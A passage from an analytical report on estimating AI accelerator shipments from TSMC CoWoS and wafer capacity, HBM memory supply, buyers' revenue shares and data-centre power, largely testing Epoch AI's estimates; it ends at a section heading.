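Nvidia's sales also suggest 14 GB200s per wafer rather than 7. Dividing revenue by price gave about 620,000 GB200s for February to April 2025, which would have used 44,000 wafers at 14 per wafer or 89,000 at 7. TSMC would have packaged most of them about eight weeks before sale, and its total capacity over those three months was roughly 120,000 wafers. At 7 per wafer, the GB200 alone would have taken about three-quarters of that capacity, while Nvidia was still selling hundreds of thousands of Hoppers and Google, AMD and Amazon also needed wafers. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's products together took 58.5% of capacity in 2025.

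The 7 may come from confusing dies with packages, since those two counts also differ by a factor of two. Whatever the cause, an estimate that uses the 7 will probably give about half the true number of Blackwells.

Larger packages also make capacity a less reliable guide to shipments. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024. But a Blackwell takes up about twice as much of a wafer as a Hopper, so the number of packages grew much more slowly than the number of wafers.

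### From year-end capacity to a year's wafers

Trade reports usually give TSMC's capacity as wafers per month at the end of a year. Multiplying by 12 gives too many wafers when capacity is growing quickly, because the lines were smaller for most of the year. Epoch AI collected a range for each year-end and drew a straight line between them:

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
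| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

Using the middle of each range, average capacity in 2025 was 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for the year. Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by 12 instead gives 840,000, 30% more. The averaging method gives 312,000 wafers for 2024, within 5% of the total de Vries-Gao used. This agreement supports both figures only mildly, because they may rest on some of the same analysts' reports.

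Chips are packaged somewhat before they are sold, so in another analysis Epoch AI shifts the 2025 window back by eight weeks and estimates 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

A straight line only approximates the growth in capacity, because capacity rises when new machines arrive. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put the wait for equipment at seven to nine months or more. Machines that TSMC ordered after May 2026 would therefore come too late to raise capacity that year.

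### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Published forecasts of TSMC's capacity in 2026 vary by a factor of two, mostly because they were made at different times. Three are from 2024. Chen and Shen quoted industry sources in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a Taiwanese newspaper. TechSpot gave a much higher figure, which TSMC had reportedly discussed with equipment suppliers.

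The more recent forecasts come from similar sources. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays the views of institutional investors. The bank Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 in July, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). The latest figure is in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises another TechNews report.

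| Date of forecast | Source | CoWoS wafers per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 70,000–80,000 |
| 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 90,000 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | 140,000 |
| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 |

The forecasts since June cluster around 130,000, so Epoch AI's range is probably too low. This doesn't affect its published results, which stop at the end of 2025, but it would affect an extension into 2026. The forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the reports repeat figures from the same small group of Taiwanese newspapers and suppliers.

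The percentage gap between forecasts of year-end capacity shrinks when an estimator converts them to wafers per year. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2026, the year's total is 1.02 million wafers. If it rises to 130,000, the total is 1.2 million. The second year-end figure is 30% higher but adds only 18% to the total, though at 14 packages per wafer that is still 2.5 million Blackwells. The timing of the increase matters just as much, because if capacity stayed at 70,000 until the end of June and then rose steadily to 130,000, the total would again be 1.02 million.

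TSMC forecasts that its CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce, which would multiply it at least 19-fold. The 200,000 wafers a month that Chen reported for 2027 is consistent with that growth if capacity in 2022 was at most about 10,600 wafers a month. That is plausible, since de Vries-Gao's total for 2023 averages 10,500 a month, but capacity can't be calculated from TSMC's growth rate without a figure for 2022.

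### Why capacity is a ceiling

Capacity is what the lines could produce if they ran full all year, and accelerator sales can be well below that. Epoch AI measures the difference by running the packaging formula backwards. It adjusts its estimates of chips sold for inventory, works out how many wafers they needed and divides by capacity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC expanded.

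An estimator who treated capacity as output would have been nearly right in the first two of those quarters, but would have overstated the four designers' wafers by 19% in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the remaining capacity went to other designers and some probably stood idle. Patel and colleagues also note that some networking chips and other specialised processors use CoWoS.

Some finished chips also went unsold, at least at first. Nvidia wrote off H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates from the size of the write-down that there were 600,000 to 700,000 of them. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of that year. At 29 chips per wafer, the two groups used about 45,000 to 48,000 wafers, or 7% of 2025 capacity. A packaging count includes all these chips, but a revenue-based count leaves them out until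 Nvidia sells them.

Other firms can do similar packaging, so TSMC's capacity is also not a ceiling for the whole industry. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) names ASE and Amkor. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China, and some of Amazon's Trainiums and Google's TPUs use an Intel method instead of CoWoS. In its June report, TrendForce expects packagers other than TSMC to add capacity of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total to nearly 200,000. A count based only on TSMC would then miss almost a third of the industry's capacity.

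Reports differ on how full the packaging lines were in 2026. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that packaging was easing because TSMC was running short of processor wafers first. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. TSMC was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20% in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Both accounts may be right, since a shortage can ease while the lines stay full. TrendForce reported in June that investors expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. Capacity was therefore probably closer to output in 2026 than in late 2025.

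### Logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

The processor dies come from separate logic wafers, and for these TSMC publishes more. Each quarter it divides its wafer revenue by process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, with names such as "3 nm" and "5 nm". Estimators turn that into wafers with

wafers at a node = TSMC's wafer revenue × the node's share ÷ average price per wafer

TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 3 nm making up 23% of wafer revenue. Epoch AI lists $6.64 billion of 3 nm revenue for the quarter, which implies that wafers brought in about $28.9 billion. The rest came from other services, such as packaging. At $20,000 per wafer, $6.64 billion corresponds to 332,000 wafers. Applying the 23% to total revenue instead would give 381,000 wafers, which is 15% too many.

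SemiAnalysis has published its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, and Epoch AI's are higher in every quarter of 2025. The last column shows the average price at which Epoch AI's revenue figures would produce SemiAnalysis's wafer counts:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
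| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suspects that the discrepancy comes from its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. TSMC charges different prices for different versions of 3 nm and to different customers, so the average changes with the mix. This is the most likely cause, but it may not be the only one, because explaining the first and third quarters would require prices just above Epoch AI's own range of $17,000 to $22,000.

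Assuming a fixed wafer price will cause larger errors in 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. If the average price rose from $20,000 to $23,000, an estimator still using $20,000 would overcount wafers by 15%. Capacity reports provide a check that doesn't depend on price. TechNode put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 480,000 to 525,000 for the quarter.

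### Why logic wafers are a loose limit

Getting from logic wafers to accelerators takes several more steps:

units = logic wafers used for accelerators × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Die yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 85% for advanced nodes, and it is lower for larger dies. For a given number of wafers, the top of that range gives 1.7 times as many accelerators as the bottom, and any uncertainty about the number of wafers widens the range further.

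The first term is the hardest to estimate, because accelerators share these lines with phone chips and other products. The node labels are also broad. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes that TSMC includes its 4 nm versions in the 5 nm category, so Blackwell's revenue appears there. Epoch AI's tables add up to about 3.8 million wafers worldwide at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025, of which the four big accelerator designers used about 10%. Wrongly attributing another 2% of the total to them would raise the accelerator count by about a fifth.

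Epoch AI's separate analysis gives a share of 12% rather than 10%, but this implies nearly the same wafer use, around 400,000 against 380,000. Most of the difference between the two shares comes from the total number of wafers TSMC made. The 12% figure assumes TSMC made the dies 16 weeks before the chips shipped, and the 10% figure assumes 10 weeks. The longer lag compares the chips with an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer wafers.

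Dies can also wait a long time for packaging. In 2023, TSMC had spare 5 nm capacity but too little CoWoS capacity, and Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had ordered H100 wafers well before they could be packaged. TSMC held the wafers almost finished and would record the revenue only when it completed them. A count of wafer starts would have dated those H100s too early, and a count based on TSMC's revenue would have missed them until the wafers were complete.

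Logic wafers are becoming a more useful limit on accelerator estimates as AI takes a larger share of them. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, which TSMC (2026) reports made up 30% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products to use just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those shares include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go with the accelerators, which have to be subtracted before estimating the number of accelerators. The 3 nm figures also leave out Blackwells, which fall in the 5 nm category and made up many of the accelerators sold in 2026.

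Even with a reliable wafer total, the mix of products is still uncertain. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of TSMC's 2026 smartphone wafers at 3 nm (about 109,000 wafers) to accelerators could yield roughly 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more seventh-generation TPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

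## Counting from memory supply

Accelerators can also be counted from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without knowing a chip's selling price or package size. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and chip designers publish how much each model carries: 141 gigabytes (GB) in an H200, 192 in a B200 and 288 in a B300. The least certain inputs are the price of the memory and the total supply, because the three makers don't consistently report their HBM revenue.

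### From chips to memory and back

Epoch AI converts chip counts into spending on memory with

HBM spending = units × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

The calculation includes packaging yield because the memory in a failed package is lost. At $15 per GB and a 97% yield, a million B300s need $4.45 billion of HBM.

The same formula can run backwards, from the supply of memory to the largest number of chips it allows:

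maximum units = HBM supply in dollars × packaging yield ÷ (GB per chip × price per GB)

Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If one model had used all of it, the ceilings would have been:

| Chip | HBM per chip | Cost of the memory at $15 per GB | Maximum units |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | $2,100 | 5.1 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | $2,900 | 3.8 million |
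| B300 | 288 GB | $4,300 | 2.5 million |

The product mix affects a memory-based count even more than a revenue-based one, because a B300 carries twice as much memory as an H200 but sells for only about 1.7 times the price.

An estimator who knows the number of HBM stacks doesn't need prices. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* uses this method for China, where HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production, according to Epoch AI. It divides 7 million units of memory by eight stacks per chip and applies a 70% yield, which gives about 600,000 chips. The article calls the units "dies", but the arithmetic only works if they are complete stacks.

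Designers can also raise the ceiling by putting less memory in each chip. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that GPU designers are considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12. The same number of memory dies would then supply 50% more accelerators. The gain per dollar spent on memory would be only 25% to 36%, because the shorter stacks cost 10% to 20% more per GB. According to *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026), the US investment bank Cantor heard at an industry event that Nvidia preferred the shorter stacks so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. If that figure counts GPU dies, as Nvidia's chief executive does, the number of packages would be much lower.

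Actual output can fall short of the ceiling because buyers store memory. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory was for GPUs and that HBM made up 30% to 70% of the GPU raw materials. Those assumptions imply $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of stored memory, enough for roughly 180,000 to 480,000 B300s that Nvidia had not yet built.

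### Estimating the size of the HBM market

Epoch AI estimates each quarter's supply from a single manufacturer:

world HBM market = one maker's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, gives Micron 21% of the HBM market in the third calendar quarter. Dividing Micron's revenue by its share gives total HBM revenue of $9.5 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure for that quarter, although Micron's fiscal quarter ended a month before the calendar quarter. Estimating SK Hynix's HBM revenue takes an extra step because the company reports revenue from all DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. It said that HBM was about 30% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth.

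A small error in a maker's share changes the market estimate more when the share is small. If Micron's share was 20% instead of 21%, the market was $10 billion; if it was 22%, the market was $9.1 billion. Shares also change quickly. SK Hynix had 70% of the market in early 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025), but 56% by the third quarter. An estimator who kept using 70% would have put the third-quarter market 20% too low. Counterpoint calculates shares from its own estimate of the whole market, so dividing by one of those shares largely recovers that estimate.

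Annual market estimates provide a check on Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. The match is close partly because Epoch AI used the annual totals to choose and adjust its quarterly estimates. It trusts the annual figures more than any single quarter because quarterly errors can cancel out over a year.

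### Errors from measuring in dollars

If outsiders knew how many gigabytes of HBM the memory makers sold, they could compare supply and demand without assuming a price. When the comparison is in dollars, the assumed price affects estimated demand but not the estimated size of the market, so a price that is 10% too high makes a designer that used 60% of the world's HBM appear to have used 66%.

The right price depends on the buyer. Cantor also heard that SK Hynix was charging Nvidia $32 per GB for HBM4, the newest generation, while Broadcom paid $36 and AMD $40. An estimator who applied Nvidia's price to AMD's spending would overstate how much memory AMD bought by 25%.

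Memory prices also depend on the type of sale. The broker Sinolink Securities puts spot prices at four to five times long-term contract prices, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). Contract prices are the better guide for most chips. Micron had agreed the price and volume of its entire 2026 supply by December 2025, according to MarketBeat's (2025) record of the company's earnings call.

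HBM prices are now rising so fast that the year of the price matters too. The market researcher TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from $13.36 to $29.60 per gigabyte (GB), according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. One forecast in 金融界's article puts the 2026 market at $54.6 billion. At the 2026 price, that buys 4.1 billion GB, enough for about 14 million B300s. Using the 2027 price by mistake would give about 6 million.

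Forecasts for 2027 are hard to reconcile. Micron expects the market to pass $100 billion that year, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. At TrendForce's forecast price, $100 billion would buy 3.4 billion GB, less than in 2026. But TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to increase their capacity for stacking memory by 42% by the end of 2027. Either the market will be far larger than $100 billion or the price forecast is too high.

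Comparing sales growth with growth in quantity is another check on prices. TrendForce (2025) forecast that HBM use would grow by more than 70% in 2026. If sales grow by 58%, as the $54.6 billion forecast implies, the average price falls by about 7%, from $14.40 per GB in 2025 to $13.36. That is consistent with the $15 per GB used above for the memory in a B300.

The same check fails for 2025. TrendForce projected that AI chips would use over 130% more HBM, but Micron's totals imply that sales grew by 94%, even though the price of HBM3E, the main type that year, rose by 5% to 10%. Part of the difference may come from memory bought in 2024 and used in 2025, which makes use grow faster than sales.

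### Dividing the memory among designers

Epoch AI compared its estimates of who used the world's HBM in 2025, by value, with TrendForce's:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

The two agree closely on Nvidia, which matters most for the total, but much less closely on the others. The gap for AMD is 3% of a $35 billion market, or about $1 billion of memory. At $15 per GB, that is enough for about 240,000 of AMD's MI350X chips, which also carry 288 GB each. Those chips would sell for more than $5 billion, while Epoch AI estimates AMD's accelerator revenue for the whole year at $7.2 billion. AMD may have bought memory well before it needed it or paid more per GB than Epoch AI assumes. If neither is true, at least one of the two estimates of AMD's share is wrong.

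Even the match for Nvidia doesn't by itself confirm the number of chips, because a chip count 10% too low and a memory price 10% too high would together leave Nvidia's share nearly unchanged.

### The unassigned memory of late 2024

Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' estimated use from the market, leaving a residual that includes memory used by other chip designers, memory in storage and any errors in the model. In the last quarter of 2024, the residual was about $2.65 billion, or 36% of a $7.5 billion market, though Epoch AI's FAQ gives 38% for the same quarter. Epoch AI connects the residual with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took full effect on 31 December.

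*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the controls and that date. Epoch AI values them at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or 50% to 63% of the residual. The valuation assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older type, at $12 to $15 per GB. Asia Times reported that most Chinese firms wanted HBM2E, which supports the assumption. If the stacks held 24 GB each, they would be worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly the whole residual.

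Samsung's results also fit the stockpiling explanation. Samsung (2025) reported that its HBM sales fell in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of export controls and partly because customers were waiting for an improved product. An analyst quoted in Fidelity's *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales* estimated that Chinese demand for AI chips fell that quarter because customers had bought early. Epoch AI's residual dropped to about $940 million, or 15% of supply.

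Model error could still account for much of the increase in unassigned HBM at the end of 2024. The four designers used 64% to 68% of the world's HBM throughout that year, so about a third was unassigned in every quarter. This residual grew mainly in dollars, from $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth. If the fourth-quarter market was 10% smaller than estimated, at $6.75 billion, the residual would be $1.9 billion and most of the increase would disappear.

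Only a much larger error would remove the residual altogether. The fourth-quarter market would have to be 35% smaller than Epoch AI estimated, which would make it about the same size as in the third quarter. That is hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's statement that HBM had risen from 30% to 40% of its DRAM revenue.

The estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI calculates the market from SK Hynix's or Micron's revenue, so Samsung's December shipments affect the total only through Counterpoint's market shares. If Counterpoint missed some of those shipments, the market and the residual were both larger than estimated.

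Timing is another possible source of error. To allow for the eight weeks between packaging and sale, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the memory to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale. Adding the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 removes any mistake in dividing memory between those two quarters. Their combined residual is $3.6 billion, or 26% of supply. The residual was about 33% of supply in the first nine months of 2024 and 9% in the last nine months of 2025.

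A wrong lag can't explain such a large and lasting fall. The loss of Chinese buyers probably explains much of it, since Asia Times reported that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Some of the unassigned memory may have gone to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, or been stored for Blackwell chips, which were just beginning to ship.

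## Counting from buyers' spending and data centres

Revenue, wafers and memory all measure chips on their way out of the maker's hands. A buyer-side count looks at where the chips went, and it can test a total in two ways. If an estimator knows how many chips one buyer has and what share of all purchases that buyer made, then

total units = one buyer's units ÷ that buyer's share

Alternatively, the estimator can start with the total, subtract the holdings of every buyer with a usable estimate, and check whether the remaining customers could plausibly own the rest.

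Dividing one buyer's purchases by its small share of Nvidia's revenue magnifies errors in the estimated total. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%, which would imply 3.1 million Hopper chips in total. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought only 224,000, which at the same share implies 2.0 million. Epoch AI's own estimate of the total, based on revenue and prices, is about 2.7 million. Meta never confirmed that it carried out its plan, so this evidence is consistent with 2.7 million but also with totals a quarter lower or 14% higher.

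### Shares of Nvidia's revenue

Omdia estimated how many Hoppers each large customer bought in 2024. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated each customer's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch AI converted Omdia's chips into revenue shares to compare the two:

| Buyer | Hoppers in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of revenue implied by Omdia | Share of revenue (Bloomberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
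| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | not estimated |

The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the conversion assumes that the five buyers made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure Epoch AI chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's. Only the ratios between buyers test whether the two sources agree. Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 2.2 times as much as Meta, close to Bloomberg's 2.0 times. Omdia also estimates that Amazon bought 16% more than Google, compared with 34% more in Bloomberg's estimate, and an earlier Bloomberg estimate had Google ahead.

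The five buyers in Omdia's data bought 1.2 million Hoppers. If they accounted for about 51% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (45% of its total revenue), the total would be roughly 2.3 million Hoppers, well below 2.7 million. Epoch AI suggests that Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

Turning a revenue share into a chip share takes two more adjustments. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of the total becomes about 21% of data-centre revenue. Large buyers also pay less per chip. If buyers with a share h of the market get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

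(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis estimates that large buyers get a discount of 5% to 10%. If they buy half of all chips, their share of chips is 3% to 6% larger than their share of revenue.

Omdia's counts of MI300X purchases by four large customers in 2024 add up to nearly all the MI300Xs that Epoch AI believes AMD sold that year. But Meta accounts for about 50% and Microsoft for 30%, and Epoch AI treats both shares as high-end estimates because two buyers rarely take so much of a market. If smaller customers bought MI300Xs that Omdia left out, AMD sold more than Epoch AI estimates.

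### Which companies count as hyperscalers

Nvidia states how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, which limits how far these shares can be wrong, but the labels it uses for those customers change. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. In early 2026 Nvidia's finance chief referred to the "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers", which supports that reading of "hyperscalers".

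The analysts estimated that Microsoft, Amazon and Google accounted for about 37% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Oracle's share was below 8%, so the four cloud providers had less than 45%. Nvidia put the share of "large cloud providers" at about 50% for most of 2025. Epoch AI takes the term to mean these four companies, in which case their share must have risen by at least five points, and adding Meta would bring the total to more than 60%. If Nvidia's figure already included Meta, the share need hardly have risen, because the analysts' 2024 estimate for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google was 48%.

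The "Hyperscale" category that NVIDIA introduced in May 2026 allows a check on this reading. In August, NVIDIA moved one unnamed company into it and restated the earlier quarters again. The table sets both versions, as shares of data-centre revenue, beside what Nvidia had said at the time:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
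| July 2024 | Cloud providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

In two of the quarters, the May figure for Hyperscale is smaller than the figure for large cloud providers alone, though it should be at least as large if the category contains all of them and Meta. Either Nvidia left out a company it used to count as a cloud provider, or it changed how it attributes chips sold through server makers. Nvidia estimates these indirect sales from purchase orders and its own sales data, so its customer shares are partly estimates too.

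The August change moved $18.1 billion of fiscal 2026 revenue and raised Hyperscale's share for the year from 54.5% to 63.9%, though Nvidia had sold the same chips. Figures from secwatch.observer put the share at 56% for the quarter to October 2026. The large buyers' share therefore looks steady when compared with the May version of the 2025 figures, but appears to have fallen when compared with the August version.

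### Testing shares against capital spending

Companies publish their capital spending but not how much of it goes on chips. Epoch AI therefore uses it to test a buyer's assumed share:

Nvidia's part of capital spending = buyer's share × Nvidia's data-centre revenue ÷ buyer's capital spending

The test works best for Microsoft and Meta, which get most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Microsoft accounts for 21% of Nvidia's sales and Meta for 11%, Nvidia's share of their capital spending grew rapidly in 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, as expected when AI was taking up more of their budgets.

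Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%, because 11% looked too low given Meta's spending. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 was $193.7 billion, and 11% of that is $21 billion, or 30% of the $72 billion Meta spent in calendar 2025. That would mean the fraction of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia fell from 2024, which seemed wrong when AI was presumably driving the growth in spending. A 13% share gives $25 billion, or 35% of Meta's spending, a slightly higher percentage than in 2024.

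This judgement about the likely trend isn't based on any record of what Meta bought. If Meta's spending on buildings and power equipment grew faster than its spending on chips, Nvidia's share of the budget could have fallen even as AI's share rose. Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases from capital spending, which gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI regards those results as consistent with its shares, but they don't support raising Meta's. The two points amount to $3.9 billion, or roughly 85,000 GB200s after subtracting networking.

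Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, which suggested a 6% share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its capital on equipment. Estimates for Amazon and Google are harder to test because both companies also build data centres for their own chips, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses.

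Press reports of spending on a single project are even less reliable. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI. That is $100,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI puts the cost at under $50,000 even with networking. Dividing the $40 billion by Epoch AI's figure would give more than twice the reported number of chips. The total may include other equipment or a later expansion.

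### From megawatts to GPUs at CoreWeave

Revenue shares and capital spending are both measured in money, so neither can reveal a wrong chip price. Electrical capacity can, because a chip's power needs don't depend on its price. The best-documented case is CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud", the industry's term for a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips.

CoreWeave disclosed both GPUs and power when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. If it retired nothing in between, it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

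290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts. Power use beyond that comes from other parts of the server and from equipment such as network switches. As a cross-check, Epoch AI took the 1,275 watts per GPU that an H100 server draws and added 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 1,454 watts per GPU.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which reached 850 MW by the end of the year. Blackwells need more than 1,472 watts each, so dividing all 850 MW by that figure gives too many GPUs (577,000). Epoch AI uses 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300. It assumes that CoreWeave bought Hoppers and Blackwells in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that there was a delay between Nvidia selling a chip and the chip's first use. On those assumptions, the 490 MW added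 in 2025 powered about 247,000 GPUs, bringing the fleet to 497,000, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then tested the count against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that customers rented the GPUs 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell. At those rates the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This rules out a gross error in the count but not a moderate one, because the same GPUs would have earned $4.3 billion at 70% use and $5.5 billion at 90%.

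### Why CoreWeave's interval is so narrow

The 90% interval for CoreWeave's fleet is 758,000 to 805,000 H100-equivalents, only 3% either side of the median. One reason the interval is so narrow is that CoreWeave disclosed its first 250,000 GPUs, so most of the uncertainty is about those added in 2025. For these, Epoch AI varied its assumptions about Nvidia's sales of each chip, the delay before installation and the extra power that Blackwell systems need.

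The simulation assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of GPUs as other customers. If every GPU it added in 2025 had been a GB200, 490 MW would have powered 236,000 of them, or nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the 556,000 upper end of Epoch AI's interval for that year's additions. CoreWeave was renting out GB200 racks by February 2025, so it quite possibly bought a larger share of Blackwell GPUs than average.

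Epoch AI also assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts cover only computing equipment, not cooling or other building loads. This assumption is probably safe here, because if the reported power included 30% for the building, each Hopper would have had about 1,130 watts for computing, less than its server alone requires.

A comparison with Abilene raises a more serious doubt about the CoreWeave estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site had 510,000 H100-equivalents and 590 MW in March 2026, or 864 H100-equivalents per MW. At that ratio CoreWeave would have 734,000, which Epoch AI treats as agreeing with the estimate. But Abilene uses Blackwells, which provide far more computing power per watt, while more than half of CoreWeave's GPUs are Hoppers. CoreWeave should therefore have had fewer H100-equivalents per MW than Abilene, but the estimate gives it more.

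Abilene's figures imply about 2,900 watts per Blackwell, while Epoch AI uses 2,080 for CoreWeave's B200s. The gap may be because some of Abilene's power was available before the chips were installed. But if Blackwells did need 2,900 watts each, CoreWeave would have had about 50,000 fewer GPUs and a total of about 650,000 H100-equivalents, far below the interval.

The interval is much wider in Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for OpenAI, which accounts for more of these errors. It converts 1.9 gigawatts (GW) into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by a similar method, but allows for a 10% chance that the disclosed power covers whole buildings, errors in the power figure itself, and a wide range for equipment outside the server. The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, more than a quarter either side of the estimate. Some of the extra width is justified because OpenAI disclosed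 no GPU counts, but 3% is too narrow for CoreWeave.

Applying one site's figures to a company's whole fleet is riskier still. Epoch AI's count of Trainium2 chips had been far too high because of inferences from one Amazon data-centre project, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

### Installed chips trail shipments

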